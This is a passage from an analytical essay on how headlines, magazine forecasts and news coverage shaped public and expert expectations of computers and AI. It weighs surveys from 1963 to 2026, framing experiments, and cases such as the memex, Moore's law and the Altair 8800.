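Martin relies on four surveys to show that the public took up the image. In the earliest and most important, conducted in 1963, IBM researcher Robert Lee had interviewers ask roughly 3,000 American adults whether they agreed with a series of statements about computers. The statements included that computers "can think like a human being thinks" and that "there is no limit to what these machines can do".

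Lee used factor analysis, a method that finds which answers tend to go together, and found two groups. Statements in one group described the computer as a beneficial tool, and Lee named the other the "awesome thinking machine" view. The two views were independent, so a person could hold both or neither.

Factor analysis does not measure how many people hold a view. If 90% of a sample reject every statement about thinking machines and the other 10% accept them all, the analysis will still produce a strong factor. Martin writes that "a significant number of people" in all four surveys still thought of computers as awesome thinking machines, but she gives no percentages, so the number could be a tenth of the public or half of it.

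The statements' wording was also a problem. One called "electronic brain machines" strange and frightening, so the interviewers were using the newspapers' metaphor. Others were hardly mistaken beliefs. A person who agreed that computers "stagger your imagination" may simply have heard that one could calculate a shell's path before the shell landed.

The American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS) and Time surveyed about 1,000 American adults in 1971. Some of the results appear in Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976), which repeated several of the questions about four years later. In 1971, 54% agreed that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number, and roughly nine in ten thought nobody could escape the influence of computers. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972)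 describes a national survey, probably the AFIPS and Time one, in which a majority believed computers were making life better.

Creative Computing, a magazine for hobbyists and teachers, questioned 300 adults and 543 young people. Of the adults, 37% thought computers dehumanised society, down from an earlier figure of 54%. The fall may reflect a change in opinion, or only that the magazine reached people who liked computers. Among the adults, 73% agreed that a computer was a tool "just like a hammer or lathe". The published results include no question about whether computers think.

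| Survey | Who answered | A sample of the public? | Finding closest to thinking or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, 1963 | About 3,000 American adults | Yes | "Awesome thinking machine" was one of two main attitudes |
| AFIPS and Time, 1971 | About 1,000 American adults | Yes | Martin gives no percentage |
| Creative Computing, about 1975 | 300 adults and 543 young people | Doubtful | 73% of adults called the computer a tool |
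| Morrison, 1981 | Students at an Australian university | No | Negative attitudes formed the largest factor |
| Turnipseed and Burns, 1991 | Martin does not describe the sample | Unclear | Martin gives no percentage |

P. R. Morrison repeated Lee's study with students at the University of New England in New South Wales. The factor that explained most of the variation in their answers concerned lost jobs, dehumanisation and the power of computers over people's lives. Students can fear losing jobs to computers without believing that computers think, since unthinking machines such as looms can put people out of work. American headlines from 1946 are also unlikely to have influenced these Australian students, most of whom were born later.

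Another survey at the same university provides scores for Lee's statement about limits. Noble and O'Connor's *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage* analysed 271 sets of answers that library users typed into a catalogue terminal in April 1984. Low scores meant agreement, apparently on a scale of one to seven. The average was 5.4 for "There is no limit to what these computers can do" and 5.7 for a statement that computers have minds of their own which the user can't alter, so most respondents evidently rejected both. They were close to neutral, at 4.0, on whether computers stagger the imagination. The respondents were students and staff who had chosen to answer a questionnaire on a computer, so they were probably less in awe of computers than the public was.

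Of Martin's four surveys, the 1991 one by David Turnipseed and Maxie Burns is the hardest to interpret. *Attitudes Towards Computer In An Information-Intense Environment*, by Turnipseed, Burns and Hodges, repeated an early IBM study among insurance workers, who used computers more than most people did at the time. If the 1991 article also relied on a special group, only two of the four surveys represent the public, and both are American and date from before the personal computer.

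Psychologists used Lee's distinction between two attitudes for more than thirty years. *Attitudes Toward Computers* (Brock and Sulsky, 1994) describes beliefs about a "beneficial tool" and beliefs about an "autonomous" entity as the two generally accepted parts of people's attitudes to computers. This does not mean that the belief in an autonomous entity was common for that long.

### Did the headlines cause the belief?

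Martin's claim needs evidence that the belief became more common after the headlines appeared, but no survey asked Americans about thinking machines before 1946. The first one came 17 years later, and a 25-year-old at that time would have been eight when ENIAC was dedicated. Many of the people Lee interviewed can't have read those headlines, though they may have read similar ones that newspapers printed later.

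Nobody measured what people had read. If the headlines led people to believe in thinking machines, daily newspaper readers should have been more likely to hold that belief than people who rarely read a newspaper, after allowing for age and education. Lee's survey could in principle have tested this. Even if it had found such a difference, readers might have chosen publications that suited beliefs they already had.

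Martin also treated headlines as a substitute for articles, arguing that many people read nothing else. This is reasonable for casual readers, but readers interested enough to form a lasting opinion about computers were probably also more likely to finish the article, which often included the Army's denial. In her introduction, Martin cites research that found the press contributed to people's beliefs but was not the primary cause. Her conclusion that the press shaped early public attitudes is stronger than that finding.

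By 1963 Americans had encountered the idea of a thinking machine in many other places. Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* showed a humanlike robot in 1927. On election night in November 1952, the UNIVAC computer appeared on CBS television and correctly forecast a landslide for Eisenhower from early returns. In the 1957 film *Desk Set*, a television network's new computer dismisses the research staff by mistake. A popular book of about 1962, *Computers: The Machines We Think With*, described electronic "brains" that were taking over chores. Martin herself cites research by William Aspray and Donald Beaver, who found that thirty years of computer advertisements had affected how the public understood the machines.

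The machines' appearance may have contributed too. Early computers used coloured lights to show the contents of their memory, and according to the Minnesota Daily, many people who saw them flash during a calculation got the impression that the machine was thinking. The look was partly deliberate. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, had insisted on a steel case with blinking lights for the Harvard Mark I, a calculator that the public first saw in 1944.

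Martin says the headlines raised expectations that computers could not meet, which led to disappointment. Her evidence again comes mostly from newspapers. In August 1971 W. D. Smith wrote in The New York Times that the computer had "not been as useful as some of its supporters supposed", but he was describing businesses that used computers, not the general public. That year, most Americans apparently thought computers were improving life.

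Sales promises gave businesses a more direct reason to be disappointed than newspaper stories did. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes research by the historian Charles Yood, who found that salesmen and systems specialists had promised rapid gains in office productivity that had not arrived by the late 1950s. The computers of the time could do little beyond simple tasks such as payroll, and even routine business decisions proved hard to program. Senior executives were also reluctant to hand over their data to young computer managers.

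Yood nevertheless agrees with Martin that the brain metaphor did harm, and thinks it may have been the main reason computers were slow to reach their potential. The metaphor made office workers afraid for their jobs, and the industry responded with a publicity campaign and testimony before Congress. The fear was mostly exaggerated. A 1961 government study of 20 companies found that only nine of 2,800 employees affected by a new computer had been laid off. Some companies, however, moved people to other departments or waited for women to leave when they married or became pregnant.

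Martin suggests that the image of the computer as a brain slowed the acceptance of computers at work, and also that excitement about ENIAC helped computers to spread. Both could be true of different people, but then almost any sales figures would fit her account. In 1961 the president of Remington Rand, a computer maker, reported that his industry's forecasters expected 10,000 to 15,000 computers in the United States within five years. The actual number in 1966 was well above that, so any reluctance among office workers did not stop their employers from buying computers.

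The library survey gives a rough idea of how much attitudes might matter. On a scale where 1 meant most likely, users who distrusted computers rated their likelihood of using the catalogue in future at an average of 1.3, compared with 1.0 among more positive users. The difference was statistically significant, but both groups clearly intended to use the catalogue.

### Who built the image of the thinking machine?

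Martin blames journalists and presents the machines' designers as trying to correct them. Mauchly was careful to tell the Baltimore Sun that the calculator did not replace original thinking. When a high-school student asked him about doing algebra by computer, he replied that a calculating machine "doesn't know how to do algebra, but only arithmetic", and that the country would need more people trained in mathematics. The physicist Douglas Hartree, who wrote the article in Nature, complained to The Times of London about its headline "An Electronic Brain", and the newspaper printed his letter under the heading "A Misleading Term".

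Martin's other two examples are weaker. J. Presper Eckert, Mauchly's co-inventor, said that all of ENIAC's components had been available ten or fifteen years earlier. This was a modest claim, but it was not about whether the machine could think. Martin also quotes a newspaper report in which Alan Turing rejects the idea of a complete substitute for the human brain and warns that decrying human reason "leads straight to Nazism". The remark may not have been his. Earlier in November 1946, the Daily Telegraph had attributed the same words to Hartree and reported that Turing expected that, in perhaps thirty years, it would be as easy to question a machine as a person. In 1950 Turing published a paper arguing that machines might one day think, so he is a poor example of a designer who wanted to suppress the idea.

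In *Imagining the thinking machine*, Natale and Ballatore place much more of the responsibility on researchers, because many of the magazine writers who compared machines with minds between 1950 and 1975 were scientists, mostly in cybernetics and artificial intelligence. These scientists were speculating about what machines would be able to do, whereas Mauchly and Hartree were explaining in 1946 what ENIAC could do. A scientist could therefore agree with Hartree about ENIAC and with Turing about the future without contradiction.

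The difference in people and dates therefore resolves much of the conflict, but not all of it. The mathematician John von Neumann, an adviser to the ENIAC team, compared a computer's components with nerve cells in his June 1945 report on EDVAC, eight months before the headlines. Engineers were already using "memory" as a technical term. The inventors also encouraged high expectations while denying that the machine thought. They told Time that they had "given up looking for problems it cannot handle", and The Pittsburgh Press cited them as its source for the exact long-range weather predictions. A reader who heard that a machine could handle any problem might well have concluded that it was intelligent.

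In the Netherlands, journalists were calmer about automation than intellectuals were. For *Who believed in a second industrial revolution?* (2013), the historian Dick van Lente went through every issue of Panorama, a weekly illustrated magazine that reached more Dutch readers than any newspaper. In the 1950s its writers treated robots as ingenious and helpful, and made a point of linking them to the mechanical dolls of earlier centuries. They expected automation to remove jobs gradually and create more interesting ones. The alarming forecasts came from intellectuals such as Fred Polak, a sociologist and government adviser, who warned of full automation and a society controlled by numbers, and wanted the government to pay for social scientists like himself to study the problem.

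Van Lente concludes that leading intellectuals made the most dramatic predictions, contrary to what historians of computing often say. He calls this tentative, since it rests on one magazine and mainly one intellectual. Panorama was usually calm, with exceptions such as an article that imagined "mechanical brains" fighting each other in a push-button war, but it became more dramatic in the late 1960s. Other European magazines were less calm. In 1950 the German magazine Der Spiegel wrote that ENIAC worked in an "alarmingly human" way, according to heise online's *World Computer Day*.

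Van Lente later edited *Prophets of Computing*, a collection of studies from many countries. In a review of the book, Downey (2024) notes that promoters of computers dominate every chapter and that none of the studies covers how the public received the promoters' message. One chapter traces the cartoonish computers with human features that Boris Artzybasheff drew for *Time* covers in 1950 and 1965, which Soviet publications later borrowed.

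These publications also had different readers. Scientific American and New Scientist were aimed at scientists, engineers and technologists, a small part of the public that Lee surveyed. Most Americans who believed in thinking machines in 1963 are more likely to have met the idea in a newspaper, film or cartoon than in a scientist's article. Those scientists may still have influenced the journalists and screenwriters, but Lee did not ask respondents where they had got the idea.

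## News about AI and what readers expect today: surveys and experiments

Pollsters now ask people what they expect of AI and where they get their news, but seldom in the same survey. Researchers have also begun to run experiments in which they randomly assign people different stories about AI. This is the surest way to find out whether a story changes its readers' minds, but nobody did it with the ENIAC headlines.

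### What Americans expect

In June 2026 Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% felt both equally. The margin of error was 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026). The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 52% by August 2023. It has barely changed overall since then, but between 2023 and 2026 it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

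When asked about the next twenty years, 71% of respondents expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected more. In a separate survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, Pew Research Center found that four in ten expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the same period, while far fewer expected a positive one. About two-thirds thought AI was advancing too fast, and 2% thought it was advancing too slowly.

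Different wording can produce more favorable answers. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45.4% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 34.9% agreed that it would make life worse. But 69.5% expected unintended harmful outcomes and 51.7% expected unintended valuable ones, so at least a fifth expected both. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* points out that results in this field depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing.

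Most Americans who have heard of AI do not think it is overhyped. In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 4,831 of them to think about everything they had heard and read about AI. Only 22% thought people had made it a bigger deal than it really is, while 38% thought people had made it a smaller deal and 38% thought the descriptions were about right. These answers don't show that the coverage was too cautious, because a reader who believed every enthusiastic article might also have said that people made AI a smaller deal than it is.

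None of these questions required a date. The answers show whether people expect good or bad effects within twenty years, but not whether they expect a particular machine in 2028 or 2040, the kind of date magazine forecasts often give.

### The public and the experts

In 2024 Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions. Pew found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and the results represent only the experts who replied (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). The figures in the table come from Pew's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years* (2025).

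| Expectation for the next 20 years | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States | 17% | 56% |
| AI will have a positive effect on medical care | 44% | 84% |
| AI is very likely to make people more productive | 17% | 74% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 64% | 39% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| AI will have a positive effect on news | 10% | 18% |

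The experts were much more hopeful than the public, but they were also nearly twice as likely to expect truck drivers to lose jobs. Journalists had warned loudly of these losses around 2016. Eight years later, only about a third of the public shared the experts' view, which suggests that the warnings did not leave a lasting impression. Later reports that self-driving trucks were behind schedule may have undone the effect, or many people may never have seen the warnings.

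The idea of a thinking machine, which appeared in Robert Lee's 1963 survey, also persists. In 2024, 40% of adults expected AI to be able to think on its own within twenty years, while 48% of the experts considered this unlikely.

The experts' answers can't be treated as correct. Their predictions can't be checked until 2044, and Wise found that technical expertise had made earlier American forecasters little more accurate. Experts may also have a stake in AI's success, but this seems to explain little of the gap, since 55% of those at universities and 63% of those at companies expected a positive effect on the country.

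### Where people get their news

The Reuters Institute's *Digital news report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. For the first time, social media and video networks were the most widely used way to get news. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) gives their share as 54%, against 52% for television and 51% for news organisations' websites and apps.

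Few people rely on chatbots for news so far. The University of Oxford reports that weekly use for news rose from 7% to 10% across 48 markets, but Press Gazette notes that it did not rise in Britain or the United States. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* describes a Pew survey in which 36% of Americans turned first to a preferred news organisation for more information about a breaking story, 28% to a search engine, 19% to social media and 1% to a chatbot.

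Magazines are too small a source to appear separately in any of these figures. The 51% and the 36% include them, along with newspapers and broadcasters that have far larger audiences. Popular Science, which dismissed the household computer in 1967, stopped printing in 2021 and ended its digital magazine in 2023, though it still publishes articles on its website.

People also spend little time on long articles about AI, whoever publishes them. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) uses the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults. About six in ten had visited a search page with an AI-generated summary, but visits to in-depth content about AI were relatively rare. Most Americans have therefore formed expectations of AI without reading about it in much depth, at least online.

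A magazine's forecasts can still reach people who never open it, through social media posts, newspaper stories and AI summaries, but surveys would not count these people as magazine readers. A forecast repeated this way can easily lose its date or a qualifier such as "perhaps", as the 1949 sentence about computers weighing 1½ tons did.

### Following technology news

In the most informative study of news habits and attitudes to AI, *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. They asked how often people followed technology news, and measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4 by averaging answers to three questions about developing it, funding research on it and banning it.

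People who followed technology news nearly every day became about 0.3 of a point more favourable than people who rarely followed it, a little under a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary). This figure is adjusted for people's attitudes in March and for their age, education, politics and several other characteristics.

The study could not fully separate the effect of reading technology news from other influences. People who like technology choose to read about it, and they may have been growing more favourable to AI anyway. For example, someone who had just started work at a software company might both read more technology news and come to like AI more, without the reading having caused the change. The question also covered all technology news, and the study did not record which articles people had read.

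The link between following the news and support was also absent among people who seldom watched science fiction and seldom talked about technology. Films and conversation may strengthen the effect of news. Alternatively, people who often follow the news may tend to be keen on technology, and that keenness may explain their support.

In the first round of interviews, people's impressions of AI also differed from the balance of news coverage. Brewer and colleagues found that 55% of the AI news stories they examined from the period presented AI as social progress, and 33% presented it as a danger that might get out of control. When people said what first came to mind about AI, 13% mentioned dangers and 9% mentioned progress. Those who regularly followed technology news were more likely than others to mention dangers, and also more likely to mention progress.

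Other surveys have found similar links. Choi, Lee and colleagues questioned 1,206 American adults and found that those who had seen more about AI in the media supported it more strongly, while information from other people made no significant difference. In *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 1,035 Americans, people who followed technology news were more supportive of AI-made art but also more likely to believe that image generators would take jobs.

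Among the more than 10,000 people Pew surveyed in December 2022, those who had heard or read more about AI tended to be more excited about it. The correlation was only 0.15, according to the National Communication Association's *Exploring How Americans Think about AI*, so differences in how much people had heard accounted for about 2% of the variation in excitement. But over the next two and a half years, the share of Americans who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% to 47%, while the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 15% to 10%. This is probably because the people who had heard the most in 2022 were enthusiasts who had looked for news about AI, while people who heard about it later had less choice about whether they did.

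### Experiments on support and fear

An experiment avoids self-selection because participants do not choose what they read. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on the 1,936 people in the March 2020 survey. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group also read a sentence saying that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, another read that it could "spell the end of humanity", a third read both sentences, and a control group read neither. Separately, the researchers varied whether people saw pictures of home assistants such as Alexa, friendly robots, killer machines from films, or no pictures.

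On the same scale from 0 to 4, support averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the frightening one, a difference the researchers put at 0.17 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen reader of the hopeful sentence would be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader of the frightening one about 55% of the time. If the sentences had no effect, the figure would be 50%. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, which averaged 2.50.

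Pictures made no clear difference by themselves, but support varied with the combination of picture and sentence. It was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the hopeful sentence with the home assistants, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the frightening sentence with the film villains. That is a gap of 0.48, but there were sixteen groups of about 120 people each, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 between the highest and lowest. Still, the highest and lowest groups saw the combinations one would expect, so the pictures probably had some effect.

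Longer texts had larger effects in a May 2024 experiment with about 3,000 American adults. Some read a 426-word mock news article called "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", others read a 405-word one about AI's risks, and a control group read only a definition. Compared with the control group, support for developing AI, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 0.24 points higher after the hopeful article and 0.67 points lower after the alarming one. The alarming article also made people more supportive of federal regulation and less trusting of science, while the hopeful article had no significant effect on either.

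However, the control group was not quite comparable to the other two. The survey ended for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group was given no article. That group finished with 1,330 people and the other two with 829 and 877, so the experiment may partly have compared patient readers with everyone else. Comparing the two article groups with each other avoids most of this problem, and their support differed by about 0.9 of a point.

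The subject of a warning also matters. In a test of messages on 1,063 people, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and that the risk of human extinction had the least in every demographic group. A magazine cover about human extinction may therefore mobilise fewer readers than an article about risks to their children. Who delivers the message may matter less. In an experiment about AI's environmental effects, it made little difference whether the information came from a scientist or a journalist.

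All of these researchers measured reactions to what people had just read, and Bingaman and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only immediate effects. But many of the same people answered the same questions about six months later for the study of news habits, so someone with the data could check whether a single sentence read in March 2020 still affected answers that autumn.

### Beliefs about what AI will do, and when

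A reader can become more afraid of AI without changing any prediction about it, so experiments on support are weak evidence of whether people believe forecasts. The 2024 experiment with mock articles came closer to measuring belief, because the researchers also asked whether future advances would have good or bad effects on jobs, health care, public safety, education and the quality of life. The hopeful article raised the average answer by 0.40 points and the alarming one lowered it by 0.80. These beliefs about the future changed more than support did. But a person can think AI will be bad for jobs without expecting it to replace any particular worker by any particular year.

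Information can also change what people think AI is. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports a test of short definitions, and 21% of participants said afterward that their understanding of AI had changed. The two best definitions made people more aware that AI detects patterns in data and less inclined to think of it as sentient or conscious. The Army's denials in 1946 might have had a similar effect on readers who read far enough to see them.

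In three experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how headlines about AI affected the concerns of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but not less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. People remained more worried about the immediate harms than about the catastrophic risks.

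Only a few researchers have tested whether it matters how soon AI's effects are predicted to arrive. In a 2023 study, Sukyoung Choi described the effects as either near or distant. People saw greater risks when the effects seemed near, but not greater benefits. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some Americans that experts expected AI to transform work by 2026, others by 2030 and others by 2060, and gave a control group no date. The dates had only small effects on people's expectations and on the policies they supported. If that result applies to magazines, a forecast for five years ahead may affect readers little more than one for forty years ahead, even though the two would require very different preparations.

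### One article and years of coverage

An experiment that uses a single article could overstate the effect of coverage. Participants have to pay attention, they answer questions within minutes, and nobody contradicts what they have just read. Outside an experiment, people who read a hopeful article also read gloomy ones, and other things take up their attention.

The experiment could also understate the effect. By 2024 nearly every American adult had heard of AI, so the participants had already seen years of coverage, and the experiment measured only what one more article added. Seeing a message repeatedly may also make it familiar in a way that one reading can't.

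The two studies from 2020 can be roughly compared because they used the same scale and drew participants from the same pool. Reading a single sentence produced a difference of 0.18 points between the hopeful and frightened groups. People who had followed technology news nearly every day for six months differed by 0.3 points from those who rarely followed it. If each story had a lasting effect as large as the sentence's, and all the stories pushed the same way, regular readers would have reached the top of the scale within weeks. Most effects must therefore fade, cancel out, or apply only to the first few stories. The experiments are good evidence that coverage can move opinion, but multiplying their results by the number of articles published would greatly overstate the total effect.

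### Reading about AI and using it

About half of American adults now use chatbots, and about a quarter use them every day. This has changed what "artificial intelligence" brings to mind. In March 2020, people most often mentioned robots (29%). In February 2026, about three in ten named chatbots, and only about one in ten named robots or science fiction. The two surveys sorted the answers differently, but that alone can't easily explain such a large change.

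In Pew's December 2022 data, excitement about AI was slightly more correlated with using it (0.20) than with reading about it (0.15). Both correlations are weak, and people who are excited about AI are more likely to try it. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, experience, and innovation*, also found that experience with a chatbot was among the main factors related to how concerned people were about AI. But the groups that use AI more are not always more optimistic about its future. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet those under 30 are more likely than others to expect AI to harm society.

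Three in ten Americans say chatbots make them more productive, and only 5% say chatbots make them less productive. A person can find a tool useful at work and worry for that very reason about who will have the job in ten years. Using a chatbot probably affects what people think it can do now more than reading about it does, since they can check its answers themselves. Forecasts could have more influence on what people expect chatbots to do in 2040, which they can't check. No experiment has directly compared the effects of using chatbots and reading about them.

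### How to test a magazine forecast

Nobody appears to have randomly assigned people to read a real magazine forecast and then tracked their expectations over the following months. The experiment would not be difficult. One group would read a published article that predicts, for example, driverless taxis in most large American cities within five years. A second group would read the same article with the timeframe changed to twenty years, a third would read it with no timeframe, and a fourth would read an article on another subject.

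The researchers would ask all participants what year they expected the event and how probable it was within five years. They would ask separately about support and worry, and about plans such as whether to buy another car. They would repeat the questions after one month and again after six months. To study repetition, they could give some participants a magazine subscription and others a subscription to a magazine on a different subject, then compare the two groups.

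Detecting an effect as small as the one Bingaman and colleagues found would take about 545 people in each group, under the usual statistical standards. If 38% dropped out before the last interview, as in the 2020 panel, the researchers would have to start with about 3,500 people in total. Five years later, they could also score the probabilities participants gave against what happened, and find out whether reading the forecast had made their expectations more or less accurate.

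## Effects on researchers and funders

Unlike most people who read a forecast about a new machine, researchers can try to build it and funding agencies can pay for the attempt. A forecast's effects on their decisions sometimes appear in documents and citations, but not in opinion surveys.

### How a promise becomes an obligation

Scholars who study these effects call their field the sociology of expectations. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that promises do much to drive new science and technology. Promises matter most before there is a product to sell, when investors have to keep funding something that nobody can yet show is useful. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, add that expectations guide research and make it seem legitimate.

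Harro van Lente, one of Borup's co-authors, described in the 1990s how a promise turns into an obligation. A researcher promises a result, and a funder who finds the promise plausible pays for a laboratory. The researcher gains staff and equipment but now has to deliver the result. Rivals who doubt the idea may join in anyway, because they would rather share in a failure than miss a success. The promised result may still prove impossible. The Expectations Network, set up by scholars in the field in 2002, notes that early hype is often "vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes".

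The sociologist Robert Merton, who named the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948, gave the example of a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumour that it is failing. To show that a magazine forecast worked this way, a historian needs evidence that somebody read it and acted differently because of it. The historian must also show that the outcome would otherwise have come later or not at all, which is much harder. If an article raised an invention's chance of appearing by 1970 from 60% to 70%, the article mattered, but a historian can observe only that the invention appeared.

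Magazine articles also compete with many other sources of expectations. In *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations*, van Lente points out that formal forecasts are only part of the anticipation surrounding new technology, and that much of it circulates informally. A researcher who read a magazine article had probably heard similar ideas from colleagues.

### Bush, Engelbart and the memex

In July 1945 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, published "As We May Think" in The Atlantic. He described the memex, a desk that would store a person's books and papers on microfilm and let its owner link any two items and later follow the trail between them. Life printed a shortened version that September. Under the title, the magazine promised a world "in which man-made machines will start to think", although the memex was meant to help a person find things, not to think. The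 Army announced ENIAC five months later, so at least one magazine was promoting thinking machines before the headlines that Martin studied.

Douglas Engelbart, a 20-year-old radar technician in the US Navy, came across the Life version on the Philippine island of Leyte. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, he found it in a Red Cross library. He later directed the laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute that invented the computer mouse. In a famous demonstration in December 1968, he showed the mouse, on-screen editing and links between documents.

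The best evidence of Bush's influence dates from before Engelbart was famous. In *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness*, Engelbart (1962) asked Bush for permission to quote the article and told him that it had "probably influenced me quite basically". He had rediscovered the article about three years earlier and was startled to see "how much I had aligned my sights along the vector you had described". Engelbart had a reason to flatter Bush, because he was asking for a favour, but the word "probably" suggests that he was not exaggerating.

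However, he was describing an effect that he had not noticed at the time. After the war he finished his degree and worked for the government's aeronautics laboratory in California until 1951, when he grew frustrated at having no goal and chose one. In a 2000 interview, published by Invisible Revolution as *The Atlantic Monthly Article*, he said he developed his ideas about displaying language in 1960 and 1961, about 15 years after he had read Bush. The research plan he enclosed with the letter lists Bush's article among seven works on combining people and machines, so he had other sources too. The article may have given him his direction, or he may have found that direction himself and recognised it in the article.

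Bush's article predicted the function correctly but got the equipment wrong. Nobody built the microfilm desk, and Engelbart used digital computers. Tinney's drawing of a wrist computer with a floppy disk was right and wrong in the same way.

J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the Pentagon office that became one of Engelbart's main funders, may have been influenced even more indirectly. He dedicated his 1965 book *Libraries of the Future* to Bush, but admitted that he had not read "As We May Think" until a colleague noticed that it was missing from his references. He thought the article had influenced him through the people he worked with. If he was right, a magazine article can affect a funder who has never read it, and a survey of what funders read would miss the effect.

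### Moore's law as a timetable

Gordon Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a chip maker, when he published his forecast in the trade magazine Electronics in April 1965. The magazine's readers included the engineers who would have to achieve what he predicted. Moore cofounded Intel three years later.

By 1997 Moore thought that his law had become self-fulfilling. "People know they have to stay on that curve to remain competitive," he told Scientific American in *Gordon E. Moore*, so they put in the necessary effort. Chip-making equipment takes years to develop, so the companies that make it have to guess what chip makers will want. If everyone expects the number of components on a chip to double in two years, equipment makers design machines for that density because they expect chip makers to buy them, and chip makers do buy them for fear that their rivals will.

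The industry eventually wrote this plan down in technology roadmaps. The historian Christophe Lécuyer argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) that Intel could keep to Moore's law only if other companies developed the materials and equipment, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law heavily. They also set up the roadmaps, first for the United States in the early 1990s and later for the world, which listed what the industry would need from suppliers and when. These documents are much stronger evidence than anyone's memory of reading an article, because companies used them to decide what to develop.

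Lécuyer also argues that Moore designed the law as a tool for driving innovation and selling chips. But in Fortune's *Intel's Gordon Moore and Andy Grove* (2002), Moore said that the law had not been the company's driving force in the beginning, and that he had been able to say "Moore's Law" only for the previous ten or fifteen years. Grove, who ran Intel after him, said they had never made it part of the company's mission and "just took it for granted". Both accounts may be partly right. Moore's article was good publicity for a company that made integrated circuits because he used it to tell engineers how cheap they would become, whether or not he also meant it as a schedule.

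Intel's chips allow a rough test of what the roadmaps added. Its first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and its 486 had about 1.2 million in 1989. That is about nine doublings in 18 years, which matches the two-year pace, before the industry had a national roadmap. By 2006 the Core 2 Duo had 291 million, or about eight more doublings in 17 years, so the pace did not speed up once the timetable was official. The roadmaps may still have mattered, because each doubling was harder than the last and progress might otherwise have slowed.

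Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* suggests another possible explanation, that Moore's law is an ordinary learning curve, in which the cost of making something falls by a fixed percentage every time total production doubles. If production grows exponentially, as it did for chips, costs fall exponentially over time even if nobody has predicted it. The steady cost trends that the Santa Fe researchers found in other industries support this, since few of those industries had a famous law to follow. Mollick calls Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy but quotes a complaint that scholars usually treat it as a natural trajectory, studying its effects and ignoring its causes.

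Moore's law probably began as a good description of a learning curve and later became a timetable that helped companies coordinate, but having a timetable did not guarantee that they would meet it. Intel had more reason than any other company to keep to the schedule, yet it planned to introduce its "10-nanometre" chips around 2016 and did not make them in large numbers until 2019.

### A computer kit on a magazine cover

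The effect of the January 1975 issue of Popular Electronics is much easier to trace, because its readers acted within days. The cover showed the Altair 8800, a computer that hobbyists could build from a kit costing about $400. In the article, two employees of the manufacturer, MITS, announced that the era of the computer in every home had arrived. That was premature, since only about 8% of American households had a computer in 1984.

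Paul Allen bought the issue at a newsstand near Harvard and showed it to his friend Bill Gates, a student there. They offered MITS a version of the programming language BASIC before they had written it. They finished it in about eight weeks, and Allen flew to Albuquerque to demonstrate it. They founded Microsoft that April. Both men told this story consistently for decades, and the contract they signed with MITS that summer confirms that the software existed within months of the article.

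The publicity also helped MITS survive. The company was deep in debt and had hoped to sell several hundred kits in a year, but it received thousands of orders within months. Those orders created customers for software and accessories, which made the Altair more useful and attracted more buyers. The forecast about homes was therefore partly self-fulfilling, though it took much longer to come true than the article implied.

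Small computers would have come without Popular Electronics. Another hobbyist magazine, Radio-Electronics, had put a build-it-yourself computer on its cover six months earlier, and Intel was already selling the processor that the Altair used. Gates and Allen had programmed an earlier Intel chip to analyse traffic data and had talked about writing a BASIC for the new one. They learned from the magazine that it was time to start, and it led them to a customer. Without it, they might have started a few months later, and the market was changing so quickly that another company could have supplied the software first.

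### Two visions in Scientific American

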